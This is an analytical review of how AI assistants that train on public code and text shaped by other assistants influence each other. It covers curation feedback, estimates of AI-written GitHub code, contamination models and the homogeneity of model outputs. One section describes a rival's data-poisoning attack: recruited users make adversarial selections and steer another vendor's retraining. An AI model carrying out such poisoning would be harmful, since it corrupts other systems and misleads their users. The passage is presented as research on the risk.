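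Holistic AI's *Bias Amplification* also reports that GPT-2 leaned further right with each round of training on political news it had generated. Three remedies failed to stop this, including overfitting, which means training a model for so long that it nearly memorises its data. Taori and Hashimoto had used overfitting to reduce repetition, and it cut the final number of quotation marks from 5.7 to 0.8, but it also made the model far worse at predicting new text. So a remedy that works for one kind of bias may not work for another.

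### When users choose what survives

In the analysis so far, users accept whatever the assistants suggest. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) examine what happens when users choose between several outputs. Image generators, for instance, often show four versions of a picture, and users publish the one they like best.

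Their model of this choice is a standard one from psychology, the Bradley-Terry model, extended to K options. Each output x has a reward r(x), which measures how much users like it. A user who sees x₁ to x_K picks xₖ with probability

exp(r(xₖ)) / (exp(r(x₁)) + … + exp(r(x_K))).

Better outputs win more often but not always. The next model then learns from the winners.

Suppose a vendor trains a single assistant only on such winners. It shows two suggestions at a time, and users who see one of each library pick A 60 per cent of the time. If the assistant uses A at rate x, both suggestions use A with probability x², and the two differ with probability 2x(1 − x). The next rate is

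x² + 0.6 · 2x(1 − x) = x + 0.2x(1 − x).

The rate rises from 0.50 to 0.55, 0.60 and 0.65 in the first three rounds, reaches 0.89 after ten and approaches 1. Users who mildly prefer A end up with an assistant that almost never suggests B.

Ferbach and colleagues prove this in general. In each round, the average of exp(r) rises by at least

((K − 1)/K) · Var(exp(r)) / exp(r*),

where r* is the highest reward that the first model's outputs can reach. The average keeps rising as long as users like some outputs more than others, so the process ends only when every output is equally popular. If users choose among very many outputs, t rounds of selection have exactly the same effect as reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual way of training assistants on people's ratings. The penalty for moving away from the original model is then 1/t, so it weakens with every round. A vendor could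 therefore carry out a kind of preference training simply by scraping what people chose to publish.

The selection can also favour things nobody asked for. In an experiment with CIFAR-10, the researchers kept the images that a classifier recognised most confidently. They did not select for any particular class, but some classes are easier to recognise, and these gradually crowded out the others. When two thirds of the training images were real, the classes stayed roughly balanced and the average reward still rose.

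Human-written data also limit the drift in the library example. If both vendors' users prefer A over B by 60 to 40, the average rate settles at 0.63 instead of 0.60. This drift is far smaller than in the isolated loop because 60 per cent of the training data do not depend on users' choices. As with bias from private data, adding vendors whose users had the same taste would not reduce the drift. If vendor 1's users preferred A and vendor 2's users preferred B equally strongly, the average would settle at about 0.60.

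Users' tastes may also follow the models. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026), a user's preferences move part of the way towards the model's average output after every round. If the model trains only on selected output, an option takes over completely once it has a large enough lead in both the model's output and users' preferences. The starting point, including users' original tastes, can therefore determine which of several outcomes occurs. With enough fixed reference data, such as human-written text, every starting point leads to the same outcome.

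Amplification in the library example would be stronger if programmers working unaided adopted half of the assistants' average departure from 0.50. The assistants' habits would then return to the corpus through people's own code as well as the assistants' code. This would raise the loop gain from 0.4 to 0.6 and the amplification factor from 1.67 to 2.5.

### More curation, lower alignment

In a single model's loop, more curation moves the model closer to what its users want. Zhang and colleagues show that this can fail when two models train on each other's output. They measure a model's alignment by the average reward of its outputs on a test set, and ask how alignment at the stable point changes if one model receives slightly more curated data.

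A failure can occur because the curated data includes selections by the other model's users, who want something else. It can also occur when the data pushes in the right direction but the exchange between the models reverses the effect.

The paper's Example 4.6 illustrates the second case with a text model θ and an image model φ, each described by two numbers. They respond to each other by

θ = φ + λc and φ = Wθ,

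where λ is the amount of curation and c = (1, −1) is its direction. The reward is the first number in θ, so the direct effect of curation is positive. At the fixed point, however, the total effect is (I − W)⁻¹c, and for the W in the paper its first number is −0.5. More curation would lower the reward.

But retraining would never reach this fixed point. The matrix W has eigenvalues of about 0.78 and −1.64, the factors by which it scales its two characteristic directions. Each time a deviation in the second direction passes through both models, it comes back reversed and 64 per cent larger. The example therefore also violates the paper's condition for convergence.

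A different W gives a reversal in a system that does converge. Let W be symmetric with eigenvalues 0.8 and −0.8, and let the first eigenvector be (0.50, 0.87), which is 60 degrees from the reward direction (1, 0). The second is then (0.87, −0.50). Every deviation shrinks to 0.8 of its size each time it passes through both models. The effect of curation is the sum of two parts:

| Direction | Push from curation | Multiplied by the loop | Counted towards the reward | Contribution |
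|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.50, 0.87) | −0.366 | 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 | 0.500 | −0.915 |
| (0.87, −0.50) | 1.366 | 1/(1 + 0.8) = 0.556 | 0.866 | 0.657 |
| Total | | | | −0.258 |

Without the second model, the effect would be +1. Curation pushes only slightly against the first direction, but the loop multiplies that push by five and roughly halves the larger, helpful push.

This kind of reversal can happen only if the loop affects some habits differently from others. If a shared corpus passes on every habit with the same strength, as in the library example, the loop multiplies the whole push by 1.67 without changing its direction. The links must also be strong, but in a linear system like this one, the paper's convergence condition keeps their combined strength below 1/16. Within that limit, the loop can turn a push by less than four degrees, so more curation would backfire only if the direction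 of its push were already almost unrelated to the reward.

Zhang and colleagues tested the theory in three settings. In the first, they simulated two linear models with 24 parameters each and varied the strength of the link from 0.05 to 1. At 0.2, more curation of the first model improved both. At 0.9, it still improved the first but made the second worse. The simulation confirms that curating one model can harm another, but it does not confirm the reversal in Example 4.6, where the curated model itself gets worse.

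The second test used the two image generators from the convergence experiment, one with simulated users who liked warm colours and one with users who liked cool colours. The researchers gave the warm model 2,000 extra selected images per round, which raised the curated share of its data from 50 to 60 per cent. They repeated this for six combinations of how much each model drew on the other:

- When at most 30 per cent of the warm model's generated images came from the cool model, extra curation made its output warmer, as intended.
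- In one combination with a larger share, extra curation lowered the warm model's own score.
- When all of the cool model's generated images came from the warm model, extra curation of the warm model tended to lower the cool model's score.
- When the two models took 70 and 80 per cent of their generated images from each other, both scores stayed low, the colours ended close to those of real photographs, and extra curation made little difference.

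These results mostly reflect the first kind of failure, since the curated images came partly from a model with the opposite taste. The extra images also reduced the share of real photographs from 50 to 40 per cent, so the results can't be attributed to curation alone. In addition, the easiest way to raise the reward was to produce a single colour, and many of the images eventually came close to that. The experiment shows convincingly that more curation does not always help, but it provides little evidence of how often real curation would backfire.

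The last combination resembles the library example with opposite tastes, where the two preferences cancel out. None of the three tests covers users who agree, the case that matters most for shared bias.

In the third test, one copy of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a half-billion-parameter language model, summarised long articles, while another paraphrased short texts. Each trained only on data from the other. Their scores on their own tasks hardly changed, but each improved by its own standard on the other model's kind of text. The summariser, for example, got better at shortening short texts. The experiment showed that a vendor can miss a rival's influence if it tests its assistant only on the tasks the assistant was built for, though it did not show curation backfiring in language models.

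### Rivals that distort the data on purpose

A competitor could also use curation to harm a rival's model. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, Wei and Zhang (2025) consider a company that recruits people to use a rival's service and select outputs that the rival's real users would dislike. The rival then trains on these selections.

In this model, a fraction of users choose outputs according to a false reward instead of the true one. Honest users raise the average true reward in each round by an amount that depends on its variance. The other users' effect on that average depends on the covariance between the two rewards. If outputs with a high false reward also tend to have a high true reward, retraining still converges to what users want. If the covariance is negative, the other users pull the average true reward down, and convergence is no longer certain.

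The attack needs fewer recruits when honest users' shared preference is weaker. In the library example, honest users pick A over B 60 per cent of the time, so recruits who always pick B outweigh them once they make up more than a sixth of the total. If honest users picked A 90 per cent of the time, recruits would need to make up about 44 per cent.

Wei and Zhang also design the attack. The attacker shows the rival's outputs to its own users, learns their preferences from their choices, and then reverses a limited number of these choices. An algorithm searches for the reversals that make the covariance as negative as possible while keeping the false preferences fairly close to the true ones. The recruits then follow the altered preferences on the rival's service.

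They conclude that adding human-written data is not a sufficient defence. Their proof gives only a lower limit on the reward, so it shows that a guarantee disappears but does not predict how far the reward will fall. In the library example, human-written and private data still prevent most of the damage. If a quarter of all users were recruits, a lone assistant trained only on selected output would end up using B every time, but the two vendors' average would fall only from 0.63 to 0.58.

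That analysis covers only the target's model, but an attacker that scrapes the same public code would also harm itself. Suppose vendor 1 lowers the rate of library A in vendor 2's private data by ten points. Vendor 2's assistant would eventually use A 2.7 points less often, and vendor 1's own assistant 0.7 points less. If the recruits published their selections in public repositories instead, both assistants would change by the same amount.

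## How strongly real assistants are linked through public code and text

The library example assumes that assistants write half of the relevant public code (s = 0.5) and that each vendor gives the corpus a weight of 0.8 in training (a = 0.8). Much of the disagreement about the loop is over these two numbers. When their product is close to zero, rivals barely affect one another and shared biases hardly grow, but the biases grow many times over when it is close to one. Published estimates of s range from a few per cent to more than 40 per cent, mostly because researchers count different things. Vendors of current assistants do not publish their values of a.

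### Recognising assistants' code by its style

Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025), in *Who is using AI to code?*, trained a classifier to tell AI-written Python functions from human-written ones. Most of their human examples dated from 2018, before capable code models existed. To get matching AI examples, they had one language model describe each human function in English and a second model write a new function from the description. On functions not used in training, the classifier reached an AUC of 0.964, meaning that it scored a randomly chosen AI-written function higher than a randomly chosen human-written one 96.4 per cent of the time.

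The researchers then classified 31 million functions from GitHub commits (saved sets of changes) made between 2019 and 2024. The data covered all users based in the United States and samples of 2,000 programmers in each of five other countries. By December 2024, AI wrote an estimated 30.1 per cent of the functions that US users created or substantially changed, compared with 24.3 per cent in Germany, 21.6 per cent in India and 11.7 per cent in China. The share had been about zero in 2020 and jumped after the releases of Copilot, ChatGPT and GPT-4, which is good evidence that the classifier was detecting AI-written code rather than a change in coding style. But the study covers only Python, and it ends just before the spread of coding agents, which carry out whole tasks such as editing several files and submitting the result.

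Style is a less reliable guide elsewhere. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *An Exploratory Study on LLM-Generated Code and Comments in Code Repositories*, ran existing detectors on eight established projects, including Kafka and Pandas, from October 2021 to October 2025. The share of code that the detectors flagged fell while programmers' use of assistants grew. Such detectors look for code that a language model can easily predict, but people write predictable code too, especially in tests, where most of the flagged code was. Ji and colleagues also had no labelled examples from these projects with which to set the detection threshold. Their figures are better evidence of the detectors' errors than of how much code assistants wrote.

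### Counting the traces that agents leave

Many agents sign their commits or leave configuration files in a project, so researchers can detect their use without judging the style of the code. Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Much?*, searched 128,018 active GitHub projects for traces of 63 agents. In February 2026, 22.2 per cent of the projects had such traces. The upper estimate, which allows for projects that hide them, is 28.7 per cent. The researchers checked about 1,200 traces by hand and found very few clear false positives.

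A project counts if it has even one signed commit, so the share of projects is not s. Khosravani and Mockus (2026) come closer to measuring s in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*. They searched a collection of more than 180 million repositories and found 315,426 projects with at least one signed commit. Within those projects, agents' share of commits, excluding ordinary bots, rose from 1.6 per cent in December 2025 to 6.7 per cent in March 2026.

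Agent-assisted commits are also larger. In the projects that Robbes and colleagues studied, the median agent-assisted commit added 31 lines, while the median human commit added 11. If every commit were of median size, the 6.7 per cent of commits that were agent-assisted would contain about 17 per cent of the added lines.

Newer figures count pull requests, which are proposals to merge changes into a project. AI World (2026) found that agents co-authored 2 per cent of pull requests in October 2025 and 10 per cent in May 2026 across a million repositories of critical open-source software. GitHub's own figures are much higher. According to EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026), agents drafted 17 per cent of all pull requests in March and more than 40 per cent, or 110 million, in September.

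That is about 3.7 million a day. Amplifying, which tracks agents' pull requests by their public signatures, found only about 108,000 a day between May and August. Growth over the summer explains part of the gap. Unsigned work probably explains more, and so may private repositories, which a rival's crawler cannot read. A pull request an agent drafted may also change before anyone merges it, or never be merged.

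GitHub's growth suggests a rough upper value for agents' share of commits. Tom's Hardware's *GitHub says massive influx of AI-generated code* reports that monthly commits grew sixfold in a year, to 7.4 billion. If people had kept committing at the old rate and agents had made all the additional commits, agents would account for five sixths of the new total. Their share of a training corpus would be lower if many of those commits were private, trivial or duplicates.

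### Which vendors' output it is

In the library example, market shares do not affect the loop gain, but they determine whose habits count for most in the corpus. Estimates of these shares depend heavily on the method. Li, Zhang and Hassan (2026), in *AIDev*, collected 932,791 pull requests by five agents, and OpenAI's Codex had opened 87 per cent of them. Khosravani and Mockus counted commits and found almost none by Codex:

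| Agent | Pull requests, December 2024 to July 2025 (Li and colleagues) | Commits, to autumn 2025 (Khosravani and Mockus) | Pull requests per weekday, May to August 2026 (Amplifying) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 814,522 | 843 | 23,142 |
| GitHub Copilot | 50,447 | 1,127,201 | 3,017 |
| Cursor | 32,941 | 0 | 7,294 |
| Devin | 29,744 | 215,998 | 1,256 |
| Claude Code | 5,137 | 850,157 | 71,034 |

The first two columns differ because people use the tools differently. Developers often "squash" pull requests from Codex and Cursor, which combines all the commits into one and loses the agent's signature, while Claude Code usually commits directly. The last column is the most recent, but Amplifying has exact counts only for Copilot and Devin and estimates the other three.

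The split would change again if a vendor filtered its training data. A vendor that trained mainly on popular projects, for example, would learn from a quite different mix of rivals' code. In an earlier release of the same dataset, which *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (2025) describes, Codex opened 90 per cent of all the pull requests. In projects with at least 500 stars, GitHub's measure of popularity, it opened only 38 per cent, about as many as Devin.

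The name on a commit may not identify the model that wrote the code. Constantin (2026), in *GitHub Universe*, describes Copilot Fusion, which chooses a model or a mix of models for each step of a coding task. A commit under one name can therefore combine the coding styles of several models.

Output from different vendors' assistants also appears in the same projects. Robbes and colleagues found that a third of the projects using agents used more than one. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026) reports pull requests from at least two of the five agents in 8.3 per cent of 2,807 popular repositories. Vendors that scrape such projects cannot easily avoid a particular rival's output by skipping repositories, so a common pool describes their situation better than a network of separate communities.

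### Why accepted suggestions are hard to count

All these methods work best on unedited output. Daniotti and colleagues trained their classifier on functions exactly as a model produced them. In practice, a programmer may accept half a function, rename the variables and fit the rest to the project's style. Detection is even harder because people presumably tend to accept suggestions that resemble what they would have written. Robbes and colleagues cite a study at Meta in which programmers accepted only 22 per cent of an assistant's suggestions.

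As a hypothetical example, suppose the classifier recognises 90 per cent of unedited AI functions and 50 per cent of edited ones, never mistakes human code for AI code, and half of the AI functions are edited. It would then catch 70 per cent of all AI functions, so a measured AI share of 30 per cent would mean a true share of about 43 per cent.

Traces also miss some of the assistants' work. Short completions inside an editor leave no signature, developers can turn signatures off, and some prefer to commit an agent's work themselves. Khosravani and Mockus found Copilot's configuration files in 92,276 projects, but its signature in fewer than 0.5 per cent of commits. For Claude Code, they found 28,154 commits by searching for its bot account, and 850,157 when they also searched for signatures in commit messages. They treat even the higher count as a minimum.

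Undetected editing thus makes most measurements of s too low, but editing can also make them too high for calculating the loop gain. A classifier may miss an assistant's function after a programmer rewrites it, even if the new version keeps the assistant's habit of importing library A. If the programmer instead keeps the function but replaces A with B, that habit is gone, but the commit may still bear the agent's signature. For the loop gain, s should be the share of such choices in the corpus that would change if the assistants changed. This share can differ between habits, and none of these studies measures it.

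Others seem to rarely make heavy edits to agents' code when it is submitted. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* reports that only 39.7 per cent of agents' pull requests in the same popular repositories drew any review or comment from another account. This figure doesn't cover changes made before submission by the developer who launched the agent.

### Estimates for web text

Estimates for writing assistants are older and less direct. Vu and colleagues cite a finding that AI wrote up to 40 per cent of the content on popular sites such as Quora. *Epidemiology of Model Collapse* (Wang, 2026) cites a projection that up to 74 per cent of newly indexed web pages may contain text that AI has written or modified. It also cites a roughly fourfold rise in AI text among top-ranked search results between 2023 and 2025.

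The 74 per cent includes pages where AI only polished one paragraph, so it is not an estimate of s. If AI wrote a third of the words on the pages counted, and all pages were equally long, it would have written about 25 per cent of all the words. This is close to the classifier's figures for Python in 2024, but partly because of the choice of one third.

### What vendors disclose about their training data

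Vendors used to describe their data more fully. Vu and colleagues compiled a table of nine models, from the first GPT to Phi 2, and eight kinds of source, including Common Crawl, GitHub, books, news and the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. The table shows overlaps in data even where developers built their own collections. The developers of GLaM and PaLM, for instance, used a re-creation of WebText, the web collection GPT-2 was trained on.

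Their second table shows how the descriptions became shorter:

| Family | Early description | Later description |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | Version 1: Common Crawl, C4, Wikipedia, books, ArXiv, Stack Exchange | Version 4: public data, licensed data and information from Meta's products |
| GPT | Version 3: Common Crawl, WebText2, Wikipedia, two book collections | Version 4: none |
| Phi | Version 1.5: public code from The Stack, Stack Overflow, synthetic textbooks | Version 3: public web data and synthetic data |

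The later descriptions list types of data without giving their proportions. The summaries that European law now requires add some detail, but not enough for an outsider to calculate a.

The dates of training data matter because s has risen so quickly. Meta said its Llama 3 data ran to the end of 2023, before agents were in use, whereas Anthropic's crawl for Claude Opus 5 ran until July 2026. Keeping older files gives less protection than it once did, because recent activity outweighs them. Constantin reports that developers pushed code to GitHub 17.9 billion times in the latest year, more than in 2024 and 2025 combined. A vendor that sampled evenly from all pushes since the start of 2024 would take more than half from the latest year.

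Filtering training data could weaken the link between assistants by removing their output. Phi 2 was trained on a filtered version of Common Crawl, but a quality filter need not remove assistants' output, and may even favour it if it is tidy and well commented.

Interaction data create a second path for feedback. According to a notice on GitHub's *Agent-driven development in Copilot Applied Science*, from 24 April the company will train on inputs, outputs and code snippets from users of Copilot's Free, Pro and Pro+ plans, unless they opt out. These records are private data, but the assistant produced part of them. In the library example, suppose each vendor's own accepted suggestions made up half of its private data, and so a tenth of its whole training mixture. A change in habits shared by the assistants would then return through these records as well as through the corpus, raising the loop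 gain from 0.4 to 0.5 and the amplification factor from 1.67 to 2. Synthetic data from a vendor's earlier models would have the same effect if the vendor kept those models' habits in it.

Training after the initial stage makes *a* harder to define. Vu and colleagues describe how developers fine-tune models on proprietary data, and how Meta used many rounds of reinforcement learning from human feedback for Llama. Reinforcement learning rewards some outputs over others rather than training the model to reproduce the frequencies in a corpus. If the model is rewarded for passing tests, and libraries A and B both pass, it may keep the preference it learned from public code or drift towards either library. *a* is therefore best defined as the number of points by which the finished assistant's rate moves when the corpus rate moves by one point. This number can be far from the share of public code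 in the training data.

### Plausible values of the loop gain

The table combines three values of *s* with three values of *a*. The lowest *s* is roughly the share of signed commits in March 2026, the middle one is GitHub's share of pull requests in September, and the highest comes from the growth in commits. The values of *a* are guesses. Each cell gives the loop gain *a*·*s* and, in brackets, the factor 1/(1 − *a*·*s*) by which the loop multiplies a shared bias.

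| | a = 0.2 | a = 0.5 | a = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| s = 0.07 | 0.01 (1.01) | 0.04 (1.04) | 0.06 (1.06) |
| s = 0.40 | 0.08 (1.09) | 0.20 (1.25) | 0.32 (1.47) |
| s = 0.80 | 0.16 (1.19) | 0.40 (1.67) | 0.64 (2.78) |

All nine gains are below 1, so under plain copying the models would settle in every case. The size of the shared bias is much less certain. If private data pushed the average six points away from the human rate each round, the bias would settle at 6.1 points in the top left cell, 7.5 in the centre and 16.7 in the bottom right.

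In the library example, the gap between rivals depends on a but not on s. Better counts of AI-written code would therefore help settle the argument about shared bias, but not the one about whether rivals are becoming more alike.

The middle row is probably the best estimate for public code today, though it could be off by a factor of two in either direction. Signed commits are clearly an undercount, and GitHub's pull requests may include much that no rival can collect.

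Vendors could narrow the range considerably. Each has records of what its assistant suggested and could check how much of it appears in public code some months later, and in what form. Combining these counts across vendors would give both s and the market shares. To measure a, a vendor could train two models that differ only in how often library A occurs in their training corpora, put both through its usual fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and compare the results.

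Outsiders would have to estimate the link by tracking a distinctive habit from one assistant to another. Suppose a vendor with half of the market releases an assistant that uses an unusual phrase 20 percentage points more often, and a rival's next model uses it four points more often as a result. Then a × s × 0.5 = 4/20 = 0.2, so the loop gain, a × s, is 0.4. It would be hard to show that the rival's model had not learned the phrase from some common source.

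### Contamination as an epidemic

Wang instead models the link between assistants by treating AI-generated data as an infection that passes between two populations, data corpora and AI models. A corpus or model counts as infected if enough of its data is AI-generated to lower quality measurably. Infected models contaminate clean corpora at a rate β_D, and infected corpora contaminate clean models at a rate β_M. Detection cleans corpora at a rate γ_D, and retraining on clean data cleans models at a rate γ_M. Corpora go out of date at a rate μ_D, and models retire at a rate μ_M.

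As in epidemiology, the outcome depends on a basic reproduction number:

R₀ = √( β_D β_M / ((γ_D + μ_D)(γ_M + μ_M)) ).

If R₀ is below 1, a small outbreak of contamination dies out. If it is above 1, contamination can persist indefinitely in both populations. The square root appears because an infection has to pass through a corpus and a model to complete one cycle. R₀ is therefore the geometric mean of two ratios, one for corpora and one for models, each of which divides the rate of contamination by the rate at which it disappears. Wang's rates for three scenarios give:

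| Scenario | Ratio for corpora, β_D/(γ_D + μ_D) | Ratio for models, β_M/(γ_M + μ_M) | R₀ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | 0.91 | 1.33 | 1.10 |
| Baseline | 1.82 | 3.78 | 2.62 |
| Pessimistic | 5.78 | 7.60 | 6.63 |

Most of the underlying rates are assumptions. Wang calculates γ_D by multiplying a detection rate of about 85 per cent by a guess that 12 per cent of platforms use detection. The rates for models are estimates of how often developers retrain and on what data. Only β_D comes from a trend fitted to data, namely six figures for the prevalence of AI text between 2023 and 2025. Wang calls the calibration illustrative. R₀ exceeded 1 in 98.2 per cent of the parameter combinations that Wang sampled, but that share depends on the ranges Wang chose and is not the probability that the real system is above the threshold.

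The fitted rate, β_D, also depends on the assumed rates of removal, γ_D and μ_D, because Wang calculates it by adding them to the observed growth rate of AI text. As long as AI text is growing, β_D therefore exceeds γ_D + μ_D, so the corpus half of the baseline formula favours an epidemic whatever removal rates are assumed.

Even a correct R₀ above 1 would not mean a loop gain above 1, because R₀ describes how widely generated data spread, while the loop gain describes how much of a habit remains after it passes through the corpus into the next models. In the library example, assistants write half of the public code in every round. If the threshold for infection were a tenth, the corpus and both models would stay infected forever. Yet the loop gain is 0.4, so any accidental preference in the first models fades within a few rounds.

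Wang's experiments with GPT-2 are more directly relevant to the number of vendors. When all the training data was generated text, drawing it from several models instead of one improved perplexity by about two points, which was barely statistically significant. When half the data was human-written, the benefit disappeared. The share of generated data mattered far more than the number of models that produced it.

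## Whether assistants resemble each other because of the loop

Models from different vendors already make many of the same mistakes. Wrong answers are a better measure of similarity than right ones, because any two accurate models will agree on the right ones. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 349 models on 12,032 multiple-choice questions from a Hugging Face leaderboard, and 71 models on 14,042 questions from Stanford's Helm leaderboard. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42 per cent of the time on the first set and 60 per cent on the second. Random choice among the wrong answers would have given 13 and 33 per cent.

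Some of this agreement is expected, since one wrong option is often more plausible than the others. But on the Hugging Face questions, agreement was also about seven points higher for pairs of models from the same company and about eight points higher for pairs with the same base architecture. More accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers even after Kim and colleagues allowed for these factors.

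A more recent legal benchmark, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), found even stronger agreement. Models that missed a question picked the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3 per cent, less than the best single model's 90.5, although at least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions.

### Open-ended answers

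Requests with many good answers leave more room for models to differ. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 100 such requests to more than 70 models and sampled 50 answers per request from each. They compared the answers by embedding similarity, which is close to 1 when two texts have nearly the same meaning. The average similarity between two different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair.

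Part of that similarity comes from the request itself, because any two product descriptions of the same phone case will have much in common. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, therefore looked at answers to the same request that expressed different ideas. Between 20 and 32 per cent of these pairs still had a similarity above 0.8, a threshold Jiang and colleagues had used as a sign of convergence. The original pairs exceeded it two to three times as often, so the shared request does not explain all of the similarity. Schaeffer and colleagues also point out that the original work had no human answers for comparison.

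Wenger and Kenett (2025), in *We're Different, We're the Same*, did have them. They gave three creativity tests to 102 people and to seven models from different companies, and measured the average distance between respondents' answers:

| Test | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Unusual uses for everyday objects | 0.459 | 0.738 |
| A chain of associated words | 0.534 | 0.835 |
| Ten unrelated words | 0.665 | 0.819 |

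The difference remained when only one-word answers to the first test were counted. Five of Meta's Llama models were hardly closer to one another (0.441) than models from different companies were on the same prompts (0.445).

In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) asked models for single words and counted exact matches instead of using embeddings. Each of 105 models answered 96 prompts, such as "Name a tree", usually eight times per prompt. "Oak" made up 95 per cent of the answers to that prompt, but only 31 per cent of people name it first. The models' answers were more concentrated than people's in 18 of the 20 categories with human data.

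Whether models are becoming more alike depends on the measure. *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (Patel, Crossman and colleagues, 2026) tested 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026. On the unusual-uses test, the average distance between rival vendors' models fell from about 0.50 to below 0.40. On a broader set of requests, it fell only from about 0.34 to 0.32.

*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared five families of open models on 25 measures, using one release per family for each year from 2024 to 2026. Embedding distance between the families fell by 10 per cent. But the families moved apart on 14 of the 21 measures that changed significantly, mostly in wording and in how they open and close an answer. Parikh found no clear overall trend after separating small models from large ones. GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen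 models gave more conventional answers over time, while several recent Claude models gave less conventional ones.

### Libraries and invented packages

*A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages* (Twist, Harman and colleagues, 2025) provides the closest evidence to the library example. It tested eight models on 525 Python tasks that called for an external library but did not name one. The three libraries each model used most were NumPy, pandas and Matplotlib. NumPy appeared in responses to 192 of the 305 tasks whose reference solution did not use it. When asked to write the first code for projects that needed high performance, in a language of their choice, the models used Python 58 per cent of the time and never used Rust.

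Twist and colleagues also regard the number of libraries each model used, 32 to 39, as a sign of low diversity. This is weaker evidence, because the reference solutions used only 34.

The models' similarity varied by task. For a database project, nearly every response from every model used SQLAlchemy. For a deep-learning project, GPT-4o-mini used TensorFlow 97 per cent of the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet always used PyTorch, and Mistral-7B always used Keras. An average similarity score across tasks can hide both patterns.

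An existing project also limits what an assistant can choose. *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (2025) counted 3,988 different external libraries in 26,760 pull requests by coding agents. The pull requests came from 1,832 repositories in several programming languages, and many of those repositories presumably already used their libraries before the agent started work. The count shows that agents can work with many libraries, but not that they would pick a wide range for new projects.

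Invented package names are more distinctive than real ones. A package is reusable code that programmers install by name, and models sometimes suggest names that do not exist. Attackers can register such a name and fill the package with malware. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) repeats an earlier test by Spracklen and colleagues on five newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. In 199,840 responses, the models invented 2,282 different names, including 104 that all five invented. These 104 are under 5 per cent of the different names, but they account for about 42 per cent of the times that a model used an invented name. In the earlier test of 16 models, 81 per cent of the invented names were each invented by only one model.

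*WildCode Revisited* (2025) seems to contradict this. It found 47 invented Python modules among the 403 that five newer models used, and concluded that the models mostly made one-off mistakes. Both results can be true, because most invented names are rare and a small sample contains few repeats.

Overlap between two models' invented names is a poor guide to whether one model learned from the other. DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini had the largest overlap, at 34 per cent of their combined names. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 shared only 18 per cent, although the same company trained both.

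### Changes in public code

If the loop operates, assistants' habits should first become more common in public repositories. *code_transformed* (2025) tracked names in GitHub code over time and compared them with names in model-written code. Models tend not to use single-letter variable names or names that end in a digit, and both became steadily rarer on GitHub. In C and C++ projects, names with underscores between words became more common, which also matches the models' style.

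*Converging Naming Styles, Persistent Network Locality* (2026) compared repositories created in September 2025 that had commits mentioning a language model with those that did not. The repositories with such commits had longer names and more often used whichever naming format was already common in their programming language. This is consistent with models exaggerating the majority habit, but the developers who use assistants may have had different habits to begin with.

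Both studies cover only how assistants affect the corpus. Neither shows that a later model learned these habits from code that a rival's assistant wrote.

### Four explanations

*Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) attributes the resemblance between language models to overlapping web data, similar architectures and training objectives, and overlapping fine-tuning methods. Deliberate copying between vendors and feedback through the public corpus could add to it.

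Shared human-written data can explain much of the resemblance without any feedback. OpenAI built the first ChatGPT on GPT-3.5, so that model's original training data contained hardly any assistants' output. Yet GPT-3.5 Turbo most often uses the same three libraries as the seven other models that Twist and colleagues tested. In Parikh's census, it gives the most common answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 70 per cent for the much newer GPT-6.1 Sol. Later fine-tuning may have contributed to the 60 per cent, but the loop can hardly have produced most of it.

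Churilov suggests that many invented packages also come from human-written text. Tutorials often refer to a package by an informal name, and models trained on the same tutorials may all try to install it under that name. Models may also extend a common naming pattern to packages that do not follow it. The loop is a less likely cause, since code that imports a nonexistent package usually fails, and programmers have little reason to publish it.

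Experiments on fine-tuning suggest that many shared preferences are already present after the initial training. Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, fine-tuned a Llama base model on about a thousand examples, 30 of which were metaphors. None concerned the topics they later tested, but the model still developed favourite images, such as time as a river. They then added one example per topic. That image's share rose to between 48 and 92 per cent when the example used the model's favourite, but the model did not adopt an image that compared the topic to food. For time, it adopted the food image only after training on five to seven copies of the example.

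This result suggests that a little text from a rival can strengthen a habit the model already has much more easily than it can introduce a new one. It does not separate the effect of human-written data from that of the loop, because recent base models were also trained on assistants' output from the web.

Fine-tuning then determines how often a model gives the common answer. Parikh followed an open model, OLMo 3.1 32B, through its training. Before fine-tuning, it gave the answer most common among the 105 models 23 per cent of the time. This rose to 54 per cent after the first stage of fine-tuning and 57 per cent by the end. Fine-tuning can also have the opposite effect. DeepSeek's V3.2 gives far less conventional answers than V3-0324, although both come from the same initial training.

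These results count against the library example's assumption that a model reproduces the frequencies in its data. If models chose among their answers in proportion to how common each word is in ordinary text, the favourite would get 12 per cent of the answers on average, instead of 63 per cent. Shared tuning methods could therefore magnify a slight majority in the corpus, as a preference for the most likely answer does.

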